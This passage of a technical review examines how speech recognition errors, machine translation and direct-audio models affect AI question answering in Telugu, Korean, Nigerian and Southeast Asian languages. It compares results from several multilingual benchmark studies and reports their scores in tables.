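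The researchers gave the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, in several forms. Some were correct text, and others were transcripts from one of two speech recognisers, IndicWhisper and a version of Meta's Seamless model adapted to Telugu. Seamless and IndicTrans2 translated the text into English. Gemini also graded the answers against a reference, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct). The table shows the average grades.

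| Source of the Telugu text | Asked in Telugu | Translated by IndicTrans2 | Translated by Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 3.63 | 3.05 | 2.74 |
| Seamless recogniser | 3.40 | 2.80 | 2.51 |
| IndicWhisper recogniser | 3.09 | 2.61 | 2.44 |

Even with perfect Telugu text, Gemini averaged only 3.63. Recognition errors lowered the score to 3.40 or 3.09. Machine translation of the correct text lowered it to 3.05 or 2.74. With both speech recognition and machine translation, as in a typical voice service, the score fell to between 2.44 and 2.80. Akkiraju and colleagues conclude that the errors compound.

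They do not calculate how much the errors compound, but their scores make the calculation possible. The next table adds the loss from recognition alone to the loss from translation alone and compares the sum with the loss from the full chain.

| Recogniser and translator | Recognition alone | Translation alone | Sum | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless and Seamless | 0.23 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
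| Seamless and IndicTrans2 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| IndicWhisper and IndicTrans2 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| IndicWhisper and Seamless | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 1.19 |

With the better recogniser, the losses from recognition and translation errors add up almost exactly. With the worse one, the full chain loses less than the sum, presumably because some of the questions that IndicWhisper spoiled would have gone wrong in translation anyway. None of the four chains lost noticeably more than the sum of the two separate losses.

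The figures are not precise enough to show whether the losses add or multiply. If the scale starts at 0 instead of 1, a product rule predicts full-chain scores within 0.08 points of the measured ones. Each average has a margin of error of about that size, so the product rule fits about as well as adding the losses.

Translation lowered scores more than recognition did in all four chains. When Gemini received the human translations, it scored 3.52, only 0.11 below its score for correct Telugu text, so most of the loss from translation came from the software's mistakes rather than the change of language.

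### What the standard scores missed

The Seamless recogniser had a word error rate of 30%, but 83.3% of Gemini's answers got the same grade with its transcripts as with the correct text, while 11.9% got a worse grade and 4.8% a better one. Many of the wrong words were probably nearly right, since only 10% of the characters were wrong. IndicWhisper's word error rate was only slightly higher, at 35%, but its character error rate was 22%, and Gemini lost more than twice as many points with its transcripts as with Seamless's. Here the character error rate was a better guide than the word error rate to how many points Gemini lost.

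BLEU, the word-overlap score for translations, was a worse predictor of answer quality. The two translation systems scored almost the same on correct text, 37.2 for Seamless and 36.9 for IndicTrans2. On text from the Seamless recogniser, the Seamless translator led by 32.2 to 29.1. But Gemini did better with the IndicTrans2 translations every time, by 0.17 to 0.31 points, so a developer who chose the translator by BLEU would have got worse answers.

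### Satellites, ringworm and culture

One Telugu question asked for the name of "our country's first satellite". Gemini correctly answered Aryabhata, India's first satellite, but when given an accurate human translation into English, it answered Sputnik. A question in Telugu very likely comes from India, and the English version lacked that clue.

In another case, the recogniser wrote *sāmar vēṭa* for *tāmara vēṭi*, which turned "What causes ringworm?" into something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?" Gemini answered "fungus" when given the correct text and "heat" when given the faulty transcript.

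In Telugu, Gemini scored highest on culture, with an average of 3.76. After Seamless translated the correct text into English, the average fell to 2.42, the largest drop of the six subjects. Gemini correctly answered a Telugu question about who is called *kulapa* (the head of the family) in the Rigveda, an ancient Hindu scripture, but got it wrong after translation. Geography held up best, at 2.94, perhaps because place names change little between languages.

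Translation into English improved some answers. When asked in Telugu for the name of the study of soil, Gemini answered "geology", but after the question was translated, it correctly answered "pedology". The average losses therefore include both the questions where translation hurt and the smaller number where it helped.

### Weaker models gained from the full chain

Akkiraju and colleagues also tested smaller open models, and for most of them the result reversed. The table compares these models' scores on correct Telugu text with their scores after both speech recognition and machine translation.

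| Model | Correct Telugu text | After recognition and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.63 | 2.44 to 2.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.55 | 2.12 to 2.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.01 | 1.94 to 2.13 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.98 | 1.98 to 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.43 | 1.62 to 1.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.41 | 1.76 to 1.96 |

Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B did better with the English output of each of the four full chains than with perfect Telugu text, despite errors from both speech recognition and translation. This is most likely because they understand English much better than Telugu. IndicTrans2 translations of the correct text raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 2.55 to 2.67, but errors in the transcripts more than cancelled the gain.

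The product rule cannot describe the effect of inbound translation, because it gives each stage one success rate and this effect depends on the model that reads the translation. The same translation software lowered Gemini's score by more than half a point and raised Llama's by more than half a point. A developer would have to measure the loss again after changing the language model.

But the gains did not make the weak models useful. Neither Gemma 3 4B nor Llama 3.1 8B reached an average score of 2 after any full chain, and a 2 on the grading scale is a poor answer with major inaccuracies.

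### How far the Telugu results apply

Callers to a farm advice line often have other people talking nearby, and their questions are longer and vaguer than the short, clear factual ones in quiz videos, so their transcripts would probably be worse. The test also stopped at the model's answer, leaving out outbound translation and speech synthesis, which could add more errors in a real service.

Gemini graded its own answers. Akkiraju and colleagues compared its grades with those of five Telugu speakers on 400 answers and found that they agreed fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.86. Gemini's grades were 0.28 points lower on average. It graded bad answers too high and good ones too low, which narrows the gap between them, so the true losses may be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

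The sizes of the losses will go out of date sooner than the way they combine. The translation systems are several years old, and a current one would almost certainly reduce the loss of 0.58 to 0.89 points from translation.

Newer systems still lose a lot of accuracy when questions arrive as speech. Adila, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-HELM Audio*, converted written tests into synthetic speech, transcribed it with a commercial ElevenLabs recogniser and passed the transcripts, untranslated, to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows the share of correct responses.

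| Test | Written input | Spoken input |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Chinese | 90.5% | 79.8% |
| Multiple choice, English | 92.3% | 76.8% |
| Following instructions, English | 97.1% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions, Malay | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Following instructions, Indonesian | 89.5% | 58.1% |
| Following instructions, Tamil | 81.9% | 41.9% |

Recognition errors may not explain all of this. English lost more than Chinese on the multiple-choice questions, although recognisers handle English very well. Reading a question and its four options aloud also removes the layout that separates them on a page.

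The losses were larger for instructions because each prompt sets exact requirements, such as a length or a format, and the scoring software marks a response wrong if it misses one. One misheard word can change a requirement, while a multiple-choice question often gives the model enough context to guess the right option. With only 105 prompts per language, the instruction scores are rough, but a drop of 40 points in Tamil is far too large to be chance. Many questions to an advice service are more like the instructions than the quiz, because a correct answer depends on getting the crop, the area of land or the child's age right.

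## Is it better to ask the model in the user's own language?

A developer can avoid inbound translation errors by sending the transcript to the model untranslated, which researchers call native-language prompting. The model then has to understand a language it may know poorly. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a test in 12 Southeast Asian languages, gives an example from Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in the related language Cebuano, and some models given maths problems in Ilocano started writing about physical health.

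Whether translation helps depends on the translator and the model that answers. In the VākQA quiz, translation lowered Gemini's scores and raised those of the weakest models.

### Ten languages, three kinds of prompt

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of asking multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU in ten languages. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of these methods. In the first, the instructions and the question are in the user's language. In the second, only the instructions are in English. In the third, English instructions tell the model to translate the question and then answer it.

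| Language | All in the user's language | English instructions, original question | Model translates, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Spanish | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| German | 88.2% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Hindi | 84.6% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| Bengali | 83.1% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Indonesian | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Korean | 36.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Sinhala | 75.3% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
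| Swahili | 75.5% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Yoruba | 45.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% |

The paper attributes these scores to Llama 3.3 70B, but they are much closer to the figures it later gives for DeepSeek-V3.1, the other model in the study.

Translation changed scores by less than two points in Chinese, Spanish, German and Hindi, but raised them by 5.5 points in Swahili, 7.4 in Sinhala and 18.8 in Yoruba. These last three are low-resource languages, meaning there is little text for training models.

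The 50-point gain in Korean probably comes from a fault in the first set of Korean instructions, which the researchers made with Google Translate. These instructions may have led the model to answer in a form that the scoring software did not recognise. The gain almost certainly does not measure how well the model knows Korean. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained very little Korean, but the model scored 86.6% on the same Korean questions when only the instructions were in English, and 77.6% with a different set of Korean instructions.

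The middle column also shows that, among the low-resource languages, English instructions alone gave the whole gain in Yoruba and about three quarters of it in Sinhala and Swahili, with the question left untranslated. A developer can write these instructions once, at no cost per question and with no risk of mistranslating what the user said.

Even the third column differs from a typical cascade, because the model did its own translation and could still use the original question in its prompt.

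### Why bad translations seemed to help most

Wu and colleagues also ranked the questions by how closely each translation matched the original English exam question. For the worst-translated tenth, DeepSeek answered 53% correctly in the user's language and 67% after translation, a gain of 14 points. The gain was 9 points across all questions and works out at about 5 for the best-translated tenth.

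Comparing questions by translation quality mostly means comparing languages, so this result does not show that a bad translation is better than a good one. Low-resource languages have both the worst translations and the weakest scores without translation, so the worst-translated group contains many questions in languages like Yoruba, and the best-translated group contains many in languages like Spanish. Even when the model was asked in the user's own language, without translation, its accuracy rose from 53% on the worst-translated tenth of questions to about 88% on the best-translated tenth.

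For a single Yoruba question, a good translation should still help more than a bad one, but the study found that even poor translations into English did better than prompts entirely in Yoruba.

### Questions that began in another language

Global-MMLU is a translation of an English exam. Results differ for questions originally written in Chinese, Korean or Arabic. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, used Google Translate to translate between 1,060 and 1,466 factual questions from each of these languages into English. The table shows accuracy in the original language, then in English.

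| Model | Chinese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% → 61.2% | 78.1% → 67.6% | 83.8% → 77.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% → 52.8% | 69.6% → 62.1% | 79.9% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% → 59.1% | 65.5% → 62.8% | 71.4% → 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5% → 54.5% | 63.6% → 60.3% | 61.6% → 66.5% |

Translation lowered the score in ten of the twelve cases, by up to ten points. The exceptions were Llama and Mistral in Arabic. Limited training in Arabic may explain them, but Llama's developers had not tuned it to follow instructions in Chinese or Korean either, and it scored higher without translation in both.

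The subject of the question matters as well as its language. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages on neutral multiple-choice questions and on multiple-choice questions about local culture that native speakers had checked. They measured how much better or worse each model did in the local language than in English, using a log-odds scale that accounts for question difficulty.

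For Telugu and Nepali, the gap averaged −1.22 on neutral questions and −0.27 on local ones. If a model has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a gap of −1.22 lowers that to about 47%, and a gap of −0.27 lowers it to about 70%. Zhang and colleagues subtract the first gap from the second and interpret the difference (0.95) as a sign that models reach local knowledge more easily through the local language. The difference was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

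Part of the difference between languages may come from translation itself. The neutral questions were first written in English and the local ones in the local language, so each kind favours its original language. Zhang and colleagues limited this effect by keeping only translations that native speakers rated as good. Whatever the cause, a developer loses some accuracy by translating a local question.

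Weaker models understood Telugu and Nepali so much worse than English that they did better in English, even on local questions. The strongest models in the study (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) usually did better on local questions when asked in the local language.

The language of a question can be a clue to where the user is. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026) collects 2,610 everyday problems from 51 countries and regions, written without explicit hints about the culture involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, solved 44.5% of them in the original language and 36.4% in English translation. The Telugu question about "our country's first satellite" lost the same clue in translation.

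Translation does help with some material that people wrote in their own languages. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a social media post matched an existing fact-check, in 20 languages. English translations improved the results in most settings, especially for low-resource languages. This task mostly requires understanding two texts and takes little local knowledge.

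### What translated exams can hide

Translation has several advantages on an exam first written in English. The questions seldom depend on knowledge that exists mainly in the user's language. Translating them back produces text close to the original English, which the model may have seen in training. The four answer options also help the model work out the meaning of a clumsy translation, which a farmer's open question would not provide.

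Wu and colleagues checked the questions labelled as culturally sensitive, and translation helped there about as much as elsewhere. But those questions come from the same English exam, so the result is weak evidence about questions on a farmer's local customs or a local government scheme.

Tests translated by a language model can make native-language prompting look better than it would with sentences that people actually say. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models on the same questions in English, in a human translation, and in a language model's translation. On a reading test, the models scored 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's translations and 94.1% on the human ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 91.2%, 87.1% and 81.2%. Du and colleagues think that a language model's translation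 is easier for other models to read because it stays closer to the English.

Professional translators produced the questions in *DeepSEA*, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may have a milder form of this problem. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, two models did no worse on machine-translated exam questions than on human-translated ones, and sometimes slightly better. An exam's subject matter can therefore bias it towards translation while its wording biases it against translation, and a single score does not show which bias is larger.

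### Translating only part of the prompt

A prompt usually contains more than the question. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, divided prompts into the instructions, the text to work on, any worked examples, and the language of the output. They tested every combination of translating or keeping each part, up to 24 per language and task, across 35 languages. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of that generation.

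The best combination usually beat both a fully translated prompt and an untranslated one. In a Hindi test where the model had to pick an answer out of a passage, the best combination scored about a third higher than the all-Hindi prompt and nearly three times as high as the all-English one. A developer would probably see smaller gains, because Mondshine and colleagues picked the winner after seeing every score, and the best of 24 combinations will nearly always beat any two chosen beforehand. The all-English prompt was also at a disadvantage because the software had to translate the model's answer back into Hindi before comparing it with the passage.

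The best choice of language depended on the task. Keeping a text in its original language worked best when the model had to copy something from it. English instructions helped GPT-3.5 considerably when it had to write a summary in a low-resource language such as Nepali or Uzbek.

Worked examples are different, because writing their questions in the user's language can improve the model's answers. In *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Tu, Xue and Shi (2025) gave GPT-3.5 maths problems in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, each with six solved examples. The example solutions were always in English. The model solved 44% of the problems when the example questions were also in English and 55% when they were in the same language as the problem.

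In a farm advice service, the instructions and most of the manuals are already in English, so the developer mainly has to decide whether to translate the user's question. The developer can also use both versions, sending the English translation to the document search and the original to the model that writes the answer.

### Choosing a route for each question

Neither asking in the user's language nor translating the question first is always better, so software could choose between them for each question. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this. On Global-MMLU, DeepSeek scored 81.7% when it always translated and 82.3% when the classifier chose. A perfect chooser would have scored 88.3%, the share of questions that at least one of the two methods got right.

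The 6.6-point gap between 81.7% and 88.3% is larger than the gain routing could achieve, because a model that answers a four-option question twice has two chances to be right, even if both attempts are in the same language. Wu and colleagues' classifier also compares the two answers, so the service has to generate both before choosing one. That roughly doubles the computation in the answering step for a gain of less than a point.

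A prompt that lets the model decide whether to translate costs less than always translating, but it scored lower in the same study, at 82.8% against 84.0%.

Training the model to decide when to translate worked better. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026), a different pair of researchers from those in the 2025 study, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on maths problems. Their method, LUAR, rewards correct answers and adds a small bonus or penalty depending on whether calling a translator was worthwhile. The table shows results on maths and science questions in ten languages, with GPT-4.1 as the translator.

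| Method | Correct answers | Questions translated | Cost per 1,000 questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never translate | 44.9% | 0% | $1.91 | 11.8 seconds |
| Always translate | 55.4% | 100% | $3.85 | 12.0 seconds |
| LUAR | 54.4% | 20% | $1.78 | 9.3 seconds |

On average, LUAR got nearly all the benefit of translation for less than half the cost, partly because the training also shortened the model's reasoning. But in some languages it did much worse than translating every question. On the easiest maths problems in Yoruba, the model solved 9% without translation, 78% with translation every time and 56% with LUAR. In Telugu, LUAR scored 68%, compared with 67% without translation and 82% with translation every time.

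Another option is to translate only when the model's confidence is low, but the same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy in different languages. Du and colleagues set a threshold above which 95% of answers were correct in English. Above the same threshold, only 90% were correct in Tamil and 90.6% in Swahili. Setting a separate threshold for each language, using 500 checked examples per language, restored accuracy to about 95%, but only 60% of Tamil answers were then above the threshold, compared with 85% in English.

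A service can avoid the choice by sending the model both the original question and its English translation in one prompt, as ASHABot did. This requires a translation and a slightly longer prompt, but the model generates only one answer and can check the English against the original. It protects only against translation errors, because a misheard word will appear in both versions.

### Newer models and spoken questions

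Translation has less room to improve the accuracy of the best models of 2026. On maths problems in eight low-resource Southeast Asian languages, Han and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 95.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, each within four points of its English score. The older, smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 93.2% in English but 36.2% in these languages. Asking models to reason in English was never worse than asking them to reason in the user's language, but it made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the maths problems.

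With a strong model, keeping the question in the user's language and writing the instructions in English seems a sensible starting point, especially for questions about local matters. With a small model and a low-resource language, translation is still likely to work better. Model size is not the only factor, though. Du and colleagues found that eight models built on Qwen3.8 scored 14 to 18 points lower in Tamil than in English, while those built on the similarly sized Gemma 4 scored about 4 points lower on average.

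Nearly all of this evidence comes from clean typed text. Speech is more informal, which makes translation harder for some models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated text into another language and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.2 overall and 80.3 on informal language, while the open model Qwen3.5 397B scored 73.8 overall and 45.0 on informal language.

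Some users can ask in English themselves, though less fluent prompts get slightly worse responses. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that each one-point drop in a prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, lowered the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. If the user has a strong accent, a speech recogniser may also make more mistakes with their English than with their first language.

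Transcription errors probably strengthen the case for using the user's own language, if the model knows it well. When a recogniser writes *khādya* (food) for *khād* (fertiliser), a model reading the Hindi could work out the intended word because the two sound similar. After translation it has only "food", which sounds nothing like "fertiliser". In VākQA, the one test here that used real speech, Gemini did better with the Telugu transcripts than with translations of them.

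## Do models that listen directly avoid the problem?

Sending an untranslated transcript to the language model removes the inbound translation but keeps the recogniser's mistakes. A direct-audio model drops the transcript as well. Its encoder cuts the recording into short slices and turns each slice into a list of numbers. A connector then converts those lists into the form in which a language model normally receives words. The language model uses them, along with its written instructions, to write an answer. Ultravox, an open model from Fixie AI, attaches an encoder to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in this way.

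A recogniser has to choose between the Hindi words for mushrooms and mosquitoes, but a direct-audio model can leave the choice open until its language model has processed the rest of the question. Researchers disagree about how much current models gain from this.

### What a transcript loses

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, writes the loss as a difference:

I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

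A is the audio, T is the transcript, and Y is what the system has to work out, such as the right answer to a question. I(A;Y) is the information the audio gives about Y, and I(T;Y) is the information the transcript gives. Both measure the reduction in uncertainty about Y in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The recogniser works only from the audio, so the transcript cannot contain more information about Y than the audio does, and I(A;Y) − I(T;Y) is never negative.

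Suppose half of a service's callers ask about mushrooms and half about mosquitoes, and every recording is clear enough to tell which. The audio gives one bit of information about the topic. If the recogniser never confuses the two words, the transcript also gives one bit, and the loss is zero. If it writes the wrong word in one call out of ten, the transcript gives only 0.53 bits, and the loss is 0.47. A 10% error rate removes nearly half of the information because it makes even the correct transcripts uncertain.

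A good transcript loses almost nothing needed to answer factual questions or sort news stories by topic, because the words contain everything that matters. Even a perfect transcript loses more when the task is to detect sarcasm or emotion, since "Wonderful, more rain" looks the same on the page whether the speaker is pleased or bitter. A bad transcript can also lose a lot for factual questions. Transcription damaged the meaning of at least a sixth of the farmers' questions in Digital Green's tests, so a direct-audio model could do better there if the recordings were intelligible.

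The formula measures what is available to a model. A model with access to the audio may still fail to use it.

### Same answers, same mistakes

Billa reasoned that if the loss is near zero, a direct-audio model and a cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. This holds only if both contain the same language model. Qwen2-Audio, for instance, contains the text model Qwen2 7B, so if it is compared with a cascade built on the newer Qwen2.5 7B, any difference in their answers could come from the newer model's better reasoning.

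Billa therefore paired the recogniser Whisper large-v3 with the language model inside each of three open direct-audio models. A fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, is closed, so it had no exact counterpart. The table shows the share of correct answers on recordings without added noise, alongside results for a separate cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task | Whisper and Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
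|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 89.7% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Common sense | 79.3% | 80.2% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% |
| Emotion | 51.8% | 51.9% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% |
| Sarcasm | 60.0% | 68.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% |

The direct-audio models should have had their biggest advantage on emotion and sarcasm, which Billa tested with clips from television shows. Only Gemini had a clear advantage, and only on sarcasm, which may reflect a stronger language model. Pitch and loudness could still be measured in the last layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, so the information had reached their language models, which made little use of it.

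Billa compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ultravox and its matched cascade scored 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common sense and 0.75 on sentiment. Agreement on common sense was only 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model, so much of the apparent difference between the designs came from the language models.

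When Ultravox and its matched cascade were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time on news topics, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 85% of the time on common sense, compared with 25%. In 81% of the shared news errors, the transcript was correct and the language model chose the wrong topic. In one common-sense question, Whisper transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada. The cascade answered New York instead of Toronto, and so did Ultravox, which doesn't use a transcript.

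The other models matched their cascades less closely. Qwen2-Audio's agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on these three tasks, so it seems to process speech differently, although not more accurately.

### Is there a transcript inside the model?

Billa also looked for text inside two of the models. A language model works in layers, and its last step converts the final layer's numbers into words. Billa applied that step to earlier layers as well, at the positions that hold the audio. Words from the spoken sentence began to appear in the later layers. At the last layer examined in Ultravox, 34% of the word pieces matched the true transcript. For a recording that mentioned the House of Commons on 27 April 1992, the resulting text included "the House of Commons in July".

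The text is a rough transcript at best. When Billa gave it to a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the copy agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox on news topics (0.94), which a few keywords are enough to identify. On sentiment, the copy got 51% right, about chance, while Ultravox got 84%. Ultravox must therefore retain more of the question than this method can extract.

In a further test, Billa deleted the parts of the models' internal numbers that predict text. Accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on every task, whereas deleting the same amount at random lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by four points. Billa concludes that the models depend on an internal transcript. But a model that guessed on the sentiment test would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged models could no longer write a valid answer. The deletion also applied while the models were writing,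 so the test cannot distinguish damage to understanding the speech from damage to producing the reply.

### Two opposite results in noise

Noise generally hurt direct-audio models more than a cascade on sentiment and common-sense questions in Billa's tests, although noise is where direct audio might be expected to help most. Billa mixed babble noise (the voices of several other people) into the topic, sentiment and common-sense questions. With speech and babble equally loud (0 dB), the Qwen2.5 cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common sense. On sentiment, Gemini scored 2.0 points above the cascade in clean audio and 5.6 points below it in babble.

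Jung and Choi got the opposite result in Korean. Besides the cascades described earlier, they tested Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, an Alibaba model that takes audio directly and whose language model is roughly the same as the Qwen2.5 7B in one of those cascades. The table shows scores out of 100 for answers to spoken questions about a supplied passage.

| Noise level | Cascade | Direct-audio model | Difference |
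|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 81.3 | 85.0 | 3.7 |
| +5 dB | 79.5 | 84.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 dB | 76.1 | 81.4 | 5.3 |
| −5 dB | 66.6 | 73.5 | 6.9 |
| −10 dB | 51.8 | 63.0 | 11.2 |

The direct-audio model scored higher than the cascade at every noise level, but part of its lead probably comes from a better language model. Qwen2.5 7B scored 81.9 with the correct written questions, and the direct-audio model beat that with spoken ones, so its language model must be about three points better at this task. The gap grew from 3.7 to 11.2 points as noise increased, which is better evidence that direct audio helps. In the heaviest noise, the direct-audio model kept 74% of its clean-speech score and the cascade kept 64%.

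The two studies differ in language, noise, task and models. Jung and Choi used general background noise, and in Korean one wrong syllable can change a key word. Either difference could explain the conflict, but a later study makes both unlikely to be the main cause. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used English and babble noise, as Billa did, and the direct-audio models mostly did better. Jung and Choi worked on both this study and the Korean one, so the two results are not fully independent.

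| | Billa | Jung and Choi | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Korean | English |
| Noise | Babble | General noise | Babble |
| Task | Topic, sentiment, common sense | Answering from a passage | Carrying out commands |
| Direct-audio models | Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B |
| Recogniser in the cascade | Whisper | Whisper | Whisper |
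| Better in heavy noise | Cascade | Direct audio | Mostly direct audio |

How much noise hurts a cascade depends heavily on the task. At 0 dB of babble, the larger cascade in Choi and colleagues' study lost 38 points on smart-home commands, compared with at most 4.2 for Billa's cascade. A few correctly recognized words can identify a news story about football, but a command such as "heat down" needs every word. Billa's tasks were therefore less sensitive to recognition errors.

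That does not explain why the direct-audio models in Billa's study lost more to noise. Billa credits Whisper's large and varied training data for the cascades' resistance to noise, but all three studies used Whisper large-v3, so Whisper does not explain why their results differ. The difference most likely comes from the direct-audio models, since both studies in which direct audio did better used Qwen2.5-Omni. Running Qwen2.5-Omni on Billa's tasks would test this. Billa's noise figures also come from the cascade with Qwen2.5 7B, a language model that none of the four direct-audio models contains. The noise comparison therefore lacks the shared language model that makes the clean-speech results convincing.

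### Right request, wrong detail

Choi and colleagues trained both kinds of system only on written commands, which is cheaper than collecting recordings for each new task, and tested them on recorded speech. The table gives the larger systems' scores in percent.

| Test | Cascade, no added noise | Direct audio, no added noise | Cascade, 0 dB | Direct audio, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands, fully correct | 98.3 | 99.3 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
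| Commands for a commercial product, fully correct | 89.7 | 90.2 | 44.8 | 55.3 |
| Home-assistant requests, kind of request | 82.0 | 86.0 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| Home-assistant requests, names and other details | 59.8 | 65.1 | 20.7 | 22.4 |

With babble in the background, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to switch off "feet". Whisper also transcribed a question about rain on Monday as "Is it going straight on Monday?", which the cascade treated as a question about transport. The smaller direct-audio model handled both correctly.

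The direct-audio models had more trouble with details. In the same noise, Whisper correctly transcribed a request for rap music, while the direct-audio model recognised a request for music but chose rock. The larger direct-audio model's lead on details shrank from 5.3 points without noise to 1.7 points at 0 dB, and the smaller one fell slightly behind its cascade at 5 dB and below.

For a farm advice line, the equivalent would be good advice about the wrong crop. The direct-audio agents in the customer-service test described earlier had similar trouble with names and email addresses.

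### Evidence from more languages

The strongest results for direct audio in less-resourced languages come from *NaijaS2ST* by Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026), who recorded 284 people reading sentences in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English, and tested systems that translate the speech. The main cascade combined two Meta models, the recogniser Omnilingual ASR and the translation model NLLB. Its translations into English scored 54.1 for Hausa, 42.9 for Igbo and 50.6 for Yoruba on a measure trained on people's ratings of African-language translations. Gemini 3.1, given the audio and five examples, scored 69.4, 56.2 and 65.9.

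Human raters also preferred Gemini's translations. Three bilingual annotators per language pair rated spoken translations of 100 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini averaged 88.4 into English and 88.6 out of English, compared with 65.7 and 77.3 for the cascade. In both systems, a separate synthesiser read out the translations.

Billa's warning about mismatched language models applies here, because Gemini 3.1 is far more capable than the translation model in the cascade. The open model Gemma 4 gives a fairer comparison, since Maltais and colleagues tested it in both designs. Without examples, it averaged 41.5 translating the recogniser's transcripts into English and 40.2 translating directly from audio. Out of English, it averaged 35.6 from transcripts and 37.6 from audio. Neither design had a clear advantage when both used the same model.

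For translation into English, the prompt told Gemini to transcribe the audio first and then translate the transcription. So the most successful "direct" system may also have worked in two steps, but it still had access to the audio while translating.

Direct audio did seem to help with accents. When translating into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, the cascade with NLLB scored 5 to 6 points lower on Nigerian-accented English than on British English. Gemini's scores for Hausa and Igbo hardly changed, and its score for Yoruba was higher with the Nigerian accent.

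One advantage of the cascades was that their translations were usually about as long as the human ones, while Gemini's were often more than twice as long. The researchers read the 50 longest and found that all were wordy but valid paraphrases. SeamlessM4T, a model built specifically to translate speech, had a worse problem, often omitting text or leaving it untranslated.

The pattern of errors also differed from the home-assistant test. When translating out of English, Gemini made relatively few errors on names and numbers and more on verbs and adverbs, while the cascade was weak on numbers and symbols. A frontier model may therefore handle a dose or a date better than the small Qwen2.5-Omni. But the measure compared only the kinds of words in the translations, so it could not show whether a number was right.

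In *VoxSumm*, Jeon, Maltais and colleagues (2026) tested a longer chain. They had a speech synthesiser read BBC news articles aloud and asked models for a one-sentence summary in another language. In their cascade, Omnilingual ASR transcribed the English audio, Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised the transcript, and a second copy of Gemini translated the summary into one of 24 languages. The cascade's summaries scored 0.688 for similarity in meaning to a professional summary, where 1 is the maximum. A single Gemini model working directly from the audio scored 0.691, or 0.727 when given five examples first.

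Jeon and colleagues see this as evidence that errors build up along the chain. But the cascade's prompts contained no examples, so 0.691 is the fairer comparison, and that gap is tiny. A second score, which estimates translation quality, shows a clearer loss, from 0.302 for the single model to 0.244 for the cascade. Recognisers also make the fewest errors in English, and the recordings were clean, so a chain that started from a farmer's phone call would probably lose more.

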